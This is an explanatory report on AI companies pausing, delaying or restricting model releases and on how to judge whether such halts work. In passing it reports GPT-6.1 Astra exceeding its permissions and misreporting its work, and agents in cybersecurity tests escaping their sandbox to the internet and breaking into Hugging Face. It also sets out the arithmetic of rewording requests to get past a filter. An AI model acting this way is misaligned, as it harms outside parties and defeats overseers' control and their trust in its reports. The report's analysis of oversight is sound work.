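### GPT-2 and the open-weight model

OpenAI held back a model for safety reasons long before it had a safety framework. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which could write several paragraphs of plausible text, but released only a small version with about a twelfth of the full model's parameters. It feared people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam or abuse. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full one on 5 November, nearly nine months after the announcement, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

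Two computer science graduates from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already published their own replica of the full-sized GPT-2 in August 2019, after training it with roughly $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI's delay therefore kept a model of this kind from the public for about six months. Critics at the time suspected that the company was exaggerating the danger to attract attention, and GPT-2 looks harmless by today's standards. But OpenAI knew less then about how people would use such a model, and releasing it in stages gave researchers time to study this.

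OpenAI could not reverse any stage of GPT-2's release because it had published the model's weights. The same problem led it to delay its next open-weight language model in 2025. Altman had already moved the launch from June to later in the summer because of what he called an unexpected advance by his researchers. On 11 July, days before the new date, he postponed it again for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. He said that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back", according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*.

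Hours earlier, AiNews noted, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K2, a large open-weight model that reportedly beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on several coding tests. OpenAI therefore also had a commercial reason to spend more time improving its model. Aidan Clark, who led the project, said the team wanted a model it was proud of "along every axis", which could cover quality as well as safety.

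OpenAI released the model in two sizes on 5 August 2025, 25 days after announcing the second delay. According to the model card published that day, OpenAI's researchers tested the larger one by retraining it to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, because anyone can retrain an open-weight model. The SAG reviewed the results and concluded that even this version did not reach the High threshold. This is one of the few public accounts of a halt that name the body that reviewed the evidence for ending it. OpenAI didn't say whether the SAG had also asked for the delay.

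### A refused feature

In March 2026, OpenAI indefinitely halted a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. This was a feature, not a new model, but the dispute about it is better documented than most. According to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot*, which draws on the Financial Times and the Wall Street Journal, employees and investors worried about minors and about users becoming emotionally dependent on the chatbot. OpenAI's council of wellbeing advisers was "unanimous—and furious" in January when the company told them it would launch the feature anyway.

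The company overrode its advisers, then did roughly what they wanted about two months later. It said it wanted to study the long-term effects of such chats first. The advisers may have changed its mind, but investors, who have influence that an advisory council lacks, had also objected. Users who wanted a product like this could already get one from Elon Musk's xAI, which had offered a flirtatious companion character in its Grok app since July 2025.

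### Releases limited to some users or uses

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it generally. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the company gave it to selected organisations to find and repair flaws in widely used systems before attackers had a similar tool. Two months later, Anthropic documented the next generation, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, in a system card. The Fable models have since become its strongest products for ordinary customers.

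On 7 August, OpenAI told Axios that it was slowing the release of GPT-6 Astra because of the model's hacking abilities. A White House official confirmed to Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Axios thought this could be the first time that a leading developer had slowed one of its own models over cybersecurity. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from general sale four months earlier, so whether OpenAI was first depends on whether that counts as slowing a model.

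OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the slowdown. It had not announced an earlier launch date, so the length of the delay is unknown. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and security professionals can apply for fewer refusals through a programme called Daybreak. OpenAI also monitors the model for misbehaviour whenever customers use it with tools.

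OpenAI tightened these limits in November. GPT-6.2 Astra ran arbitrary code in 53.5% of attempts to exploit recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and the engine that runs its web code, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. At launch, OpenAI planned to reduce refusals only for a smaller group that it had approved separately. According to Infobae, OpenAI acknowledges that the new defaults block some legitimate security research and make the model less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work.

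Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2026 that Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns. He was suggesting at the time that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and the example served his argument that companies can be trusted to hold back their own models. Meta hasn't published enough to show who asked for the delay or what had to improve. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) lists Meta among the companies that updated their leading models in the first days of September, but it isn't clear whether Meta's update was the delayed model.

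### How soon an equivalent reached the public

| Case | Outcome | What the public got | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Postponed, in stages | A copy by outsiders, then the full model | About six months; nearly nine |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 | Postponed | The model itself; a rival's open model was already out | 25 days after the second delay |
| ChatGPT's adult mode, 2026 | Refused | Similar products from rivals | Already available |
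| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Restricted | Later Anthropic models with safeguards | From about two months |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Postponed, then restricted | The model, without its strongest hacking help | 27 days after the slowdown |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Refused | GPT-6.2 Astra | 50 days |
| Meta's Muse model, 2026 | Postponed | Unclear | Unclear |

Whether another model counts as equivalent to a withheld one depends on why the company withheld it. OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 because of its capabilities, so a copy with the same abilities largely defeated the purpose. It withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model exceeded its permissions and misreported its work. A rival's equally capable model would not have made that decision pointless, because it would have left users worse off only if it behaved the same way.

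### Why companies restrict instead of refusing

Most disputes about a release involve a few dangerous uses of a model that is useful for many others. If reviewers object only to the model's use for hacking, blocking that use gives them most of what they want, and the project team still gets revenue, feedback and a launch date. An executive can approve this without overruling either side. The company can also easily loosen restrictions that prove excessive, whereas it would struggle to withdraw full access once everyone has it. When the dangerous ability also helps defenders, the company can give them access first. OpenAI's framework encourages restricted releases by asking its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) for targeted measures that cause little disruption.

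Anthropic made a more general version of the argument in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The company said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

Much depends, then, on how well the safeguards work. Suppose a filter stops 99 of every 100 attempts to get attack code. If the attempts are independent, someone who rewords a request 100 times has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63% chance of getting through at least once. If the company bans an account after five tries, the attacker needs 20 accounts for the same chance. Bans therefore add protection beyond the filter, but both help less once someone publishes a trick that works every time. OpenAI found that the 6.2 models initially resisted such tricks less well than GPT-6 Astra, and compensated by adjusting what the models refuse.

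Limiting access to approved organisations avoids some of these problems and creates others. An approved company can have a dishonest employee or a stolen password. The developer also chooses who gets the benefit. A large bank is more likely to be approved than a small hospital, even though the hospital may run the same faulty software and have nobody to repair it.

Restrictions on customers don't protect against theft of the weights or against what the model does inside the company that built it. They also do little about a model that misbehaves without being asked. Filters and vetting are designed to catch users who want something dangerous, but a model may exceed its permissions while doing a harmless task for an honest user. This may be why OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra but refused to release GPT-6.1 Astra. It could have limited the later model to users who agreed to approve every action,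 but those users would have had to rely on the model's own account of what it had done.

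## Judging whether the halts were useful

A safety halt can be useful by preventing harm, giving engineers time to find and fix faults, or leaving behind safeguards that keep working after the halt ends. The prospect of a halt may also make project teams more careful before a reviewer sees their work.

A halt can do one of these things without the others. In the hospital-network example, the two-week halt clearly fixed a fault, because the finished filter blocked every request in the final test. But nobody knows whether it prevented an attack, because that depends on how many criminals would have tried the unfiltered model and how many of them the company would have caught.

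The length of a halt is a poor measure of its usefulness. Two weeks may be enough time to repair a sandbox but far too little to find out why a model repeatedly tries to escape it. According to Axios, former OpenAI director Helen Toner argued in August 2026 that slowing down is about companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than about a fixed delay.

### The evidence each benefit would need

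To show that a halt prevented harm, a company has to estimate what would have happened without it. The best method is probably a replay, in which engineers run the unrepaired model in a sealed copy of its old environment and see what it does. They can also watch what happens when a competitor releases a similar model without waiting, though the two models and their users will differ.

Evidence that a halt fixed faults is easier to collect. Reviewers list the known faults when the halt begins, then run the old and new versions on cases the engineers haven't seen. Fazl Barez, commenting on GPT-6.1 Astra to the Science Media Centre, asked for evidence that any improvement holds beyond the tests that revealed the problem.

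Someone should review lasting safeguards after about six months to check whether each one is still switched on, how many teams are exempt from it, and whether it has caught any real problems.

Greater caution among teams is the hardest benefit to detect. If teams become more careful, fewer projects should fail their first review, but the failure rate also falls when reviewers become more lenient. A company could tell the two apart by having new reviewers judge a mix of old and recent cases without seeing the dates or the original decisions.

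Halts may also help a company keep its safety staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost more researchers without the pause it announced in August. His claim is plausible because several senior safety employees had already left, but it is one outsider's opinion.

### Three halts of 2026

Of the halts in 2026, the one with the best evidence failed. In early July, OpenAI stopped its cybersecurity evaluations for about two days and repaired the flaw its agents had used to reach the internet. Agents found another way out within about a day of the restart and broke into Hugging Face the same week, so the halt prevented none of the harm that mattered. This conclusion is unusually secure because OpenAI resumed the same kind of test under nearly the same conditions.

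OpenAI's 11-day pause in September did much better on faults and safeguards. The incident that prompted it had already leaked users' images, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by Infocom, but during the pause OpenAI found and closed several escape routes and cut frontier training off from the internet. OpenAI might have found the same routes while training continued, so the pause shouldn't get credit for all of that work. But it kept models from using the weaknesses while engineers repaired them, and probably made the repairs everyone's priority.

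The refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra probably prevented some harm, since users would otherwise have received a model that exceeded its permissions. Without published failure rates, outsiders can't estimate how much harm it prevented or tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra fixed the faults. The refusal may be most useful as a precedent, if future teams expect to lose a launch date when their model misreports its work. OpenAI has not yet published evidence that any team has changed how it works because of the refusal.

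### Why the public record misleads

Companies decide which halts to announce, and may do so for reasons unrelated to how useful a halt was. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, the day it announced that it had delayed its next model, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story. The rise may have had other causes, but a company that sees its shares rise after a safety delay has a reason to announce the next one, and perhaps to describe an ordinary delay as a safety measure.

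Because companies seldom announce halts that are resolved quietly, the public can also misjudge why they stop work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company orders 30 halts in a year. Six follow incidents, and the company announces five of these because outsiders already know something went wrong. The other 24 are short precautions, and it announces one. Although 80% of the halts were precautions, the public sees five halts after incidents and one precaution, and concludes that the company stops work mainly after incidents. The known halts of 2026 mostly followed incidents, but selective disclosure of this kind could produce that pattern almost by itself.

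The record also omits reviewers' failures. A flawed model that reviewers approved may do no visible harm, or nobody may trace the harm back to it. Because both successes and failures are missing, nobody outside the companies can say whether the record makes reviewers look better or worse than they are.

The number of reviews the company held is also missing. Eight halts in 1,000 reviews would suggest timid reviewers, while eight in 12 would suggest strict ones.

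Even a complete list of reviews and halts wouldn't show what would have happened without them. For minor updates, a company could test this by randomly choosing half of its borderline cases for an extra week of review, then comparing how many faults users report in each half. This experiment would be irresponsible for a model that might help build a weapon, so assessing the most important halts will always depend on judgement.

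Even basic facts, such as whether a halt has ended, are easy to miss. In its post of 30 November, OpenAI mentioned the September pause but didn't say it had ended. Infocom notes that TechCrunch then asked the company whether the pause was still in effect, although OpenAI had announced more than a month earlier that training had resumed.

### What the number of halts can show

Suppose a company's reviewers have examined 20 projects and halted none. A critic might conclude that they approve everything. But if they halt each project with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no halts in 20 reviews is (1 − q)²⁰. This falls to 5% when

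q = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

Twenty reviews without a halt are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true halt rate of up to about 14%. Reviewers who halt one project in ten would still have no halts in 20 reviews about 12% of the time. The company would need 59 reviews in a row without a halt to show that the true rate is below 5%.

Even an exact halt rate wouldn't show whether the reviewers are good at their job, because there may have been nothing they should have stopped. Airport security agencies face the same problem and send fake weapons through their checkpoints to see how many the screeners find. An AI company's auditor could similarly give the reviewers a case file with a known flaw and make sure no real launch depends on their decision.

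Now suppose that 5 of a company's 50 releases have a serious flaw. Its reviewers catch 60% of the flawed releases and wrongly stop 10% of the sound ones. On average this gives:

| | Halted | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Sound | 4.5 | 40.5 | 45 |
| Total | 7.5 | 42.5 | 50 |

Only 40% of halts (3 of every 7.5) are warranted, so a project lead could truthfully complain that most halts are mistakes. Yet the reviewers have reduced the share of flawed releases from 10% to just under 5% (2 in 42.5).

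If each halt costs $20 million, the 7.5 halts cost $150 million. They are worth that cost if each of the three flawed releases would have caused more than $50 million of damage and the halt prevents all of it. If each flawed release would have caused $200 million of damage, the halts save $600 million, for a net benefit of $450 million.

Reviewers who halt only when they are nearly certain would have a higher share of warranted halts but produce a smaller net benefit. Suppose they catch 20% of flawed releases and wrongly stop 1% of sound ones. They order 1 warranted halt and 0.45 mistaken ones, so 69% of their halts are warranted. But they miss four flawed releases, and the net benefit falls to $171 million. A company that judges its reviewers by how often their halts turn out to be justified will push them to halt only when they are nearly certain.

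The three prevented disasters are also the least noticed outcomes in the table. Project teams remember the mistaken halts and the press reports the flawed releases, but people soon forget a flaw fixed before launch.

### If rivals carry on

A common objection is that one company's halt achieves little if its rivals continue, because they release the same dangerous abilities a few weeks later, the cautious company loses customers, and less careful companies gain influence. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in July 2026 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a petition acknowledging that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any lab from slowing down alone.

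Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have both called for slowing down together. If each would really prefer to slow down as long as the other did, their companies are in what game theorists call an assurance game, where the obstacle is that neither can check on the other. Reliable inspection could solve that. It would not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma, where both companies would be better off if both slowed down, but each does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so someone also has to punish a company that continues.

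The strength of the objection depends on the kind of harm. If s is the share of the harm that rivals' models would cause anyway, a halt prevents only 1 − s of it. Suppose that releasing the hospital-network model without a filter would lead to ten attacks. If eight of the attackers would otherwise use a rival's unfiltered model, s is 0.8 and the halt prevents two attacks. But if the company's own agents are about to break into a hospital during a test, s is zero, because rivals' models wouldn't cause that break-in if the test were halted. Most of the training and evaluation halts of 2026 involved models that had misbehaved inside the company, so the objection applies to them only weakly. It applies more strongly to models that are dangerous because of what customers could do with them.

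A halt can also help outsiders even if no rival stops, as OpenAI's September pause did by exposing the weakness in Brotli.

Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity evaluations soon after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. This is the main evidence that halts spread from one company to another, but it is only one case, and Anthropic had its own reasons to worry about similar tests.

Statements supporting a halt spread among AI companies more easily than halts do. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all supported the option of slowing or pausing. Their support was conditional on companies in several countries stopping at the same time under verifiable terms, and none of the companies promised to go first. Soon afterwards, OpenAI paused part of its training alone, which shows that a leading company can stop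 for a couple of weeks without an agreement, but not that one could stop for a year.

There is less evidence that rivals gained from the halts than the companies' complaints suggest. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" but gives no figure. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, the last of which Google ranks first on an index of coding agents. The site is a weak source, and Google probably began training these models well before September. Google may still have used them to win customers whom OpenAI would otherwise have kept.

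Freedom Bunker also reports that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse. The pause would be a better test of the objection, because a long pause at one company should visibly affect its rivals' sales.

Anthropic's delay to pretraining may also set the company back more than its length suggests. METR estimated that the company is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reports. If so, a six-week delay now means losing as much progress as a 12-week delay would have then. Smaller projects are continuing, however, so the company won't lose all of that progress.

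An older case, Anthropic's delay of the first version of Claude, supports both sides. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held the model back for roughly six months because it was unsure it was safe. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Claude followed in March 2023. The delay held back public access to this kind of chatbot briefly at most, and it let OpenAI become the best-known name in a new market. But it didn't ruin Anthropic, which has since completed the largest initial public offering on record.

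Shared limits like those Jakub Pachocki proposed would weaken the objection, since a company that stopped at one would know its rivals had to stop there too. In a policy post, OpenAI promises to work with other frontier labs on shared standards "with or without government support". But International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, notes that Pachocki doesn't specify which milestone in monitoring would let developers continue, how to measure it or who would verify it. Companies need those details before they can trust each other to stop.

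### Figures a board or auditor should request

A board can learn a lot about whether halts were useful from figures the company could easily record, without settling what would have happened without each halt. No leading developer appears to publish any of these figures regularly, though OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed parts of a few.

| Figure | What it would show | Closest public disclosure |
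|---|---|---|
| Reviews held at each stage | Whether the number of halts is high or low | None |
| Halts requested and granted | Whether reviewers ask, and whether anyone listens | Some individual halts; almost never who asked |
| Overrides and bypasses | How often the company works around its reviewers | Anthropic's policy of reporting noteworthy deviations from its safeguards |
| Time from first warning to decision, typical and longest | Whether the procedure works under pressure | OpenAI's timeline for one alert in September |
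| Evidence at restart, next to the condition set beforehand | Whether the company met its standard or changed it | OpenAI's descriptions of its repairs, without pass marks |
| Faults found after approval | What the reviewers missed | OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update |

The figures are most informative together. If reviewers requested ten halts and executives granted two, the reviewers lack influence. If reviewers requested none but users found six serious faults after approval, the reviewers are missing faults or are afraid to request halts. If there were no requests and no later faults, the projects could have been sound, and the auditor could check this by planting a flaw and seeing whether the reviewers catch it.

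A board should not set a target for any of these numbers. Reviewers with a target of five halts a year will find five projects to halt, and managers who want fewer overrides can relabel them as approvals with conditions. The auditor should therefore choose perhaps ten approvals at random and read the complete files, including the objections. She should also ask what counts as a review, because a company can double its total by splitting each review in half.

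Publishing every figure could discourage halts if journalists treat each halt as a scandal. A company might reasonably give its board the full details and publish only yearly totals, but it has less excuse for not collecting the figures.

Anthropic's proposed legislation would fill some of the gaps. It would require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents to a government agency within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. These rules would reveal some of the faults that reviewers missed, but not how many reviews a company held or how often its executives overruled the result, unless the evaluator asked and could publish the answer.

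### Independent ratings of company governance

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies about twice a year. Its December 2025 edition covered eight companies and gave few grades above a C (Kulp, *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*, 2025). The institute attributed the gap between the leaders and the rest partly to limited disclosure and weak evidence of systematic safety processes (*AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*, 2025).

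Seven experts graded nine companies for the July 2026 edition. Overall scores use the American grade-point scale, where 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C.

| Company | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C- |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
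| xAI | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Several of the panel's criticisms concern halt authority. The panel recommended that OpenAI end its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. It could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. One reviewer noted that Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment decisions, and the panel found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to a release decision. It also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally.

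The grades help compare how companies have designed and described their procedures, but they are weak evidence of whether halts work. The panel relied mainly on public documents and companies' answers to a survey. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify companies' claims and often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. A company could therefore improve its grade by publishing more, without making its reviewers more effective.

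The evidence also stops at 3 June 2026, before most of the year's known halts. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, warned in the Future of Life Institute's summary that companies were now planning to release systems even if doing so was demonstrably unsafe. OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra that September is a counterexample, though only for one model and one kind of fault. OpenAI has announced more halts since June than Anthropic, which has the better governance grade. OpenAI may be more willing to stop, or it may have had more incidents to respond to or disclosed more of what it did.

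The institute's survey of companies covers whistleblowing, outside testing, internal deployment and emergency plans, but it doesn't appear to cover how many reviews they held or how many halts their reviewers requested. Adding questions about both would take very little effort, and the institute could count a refusal to answer towards a company's grade.
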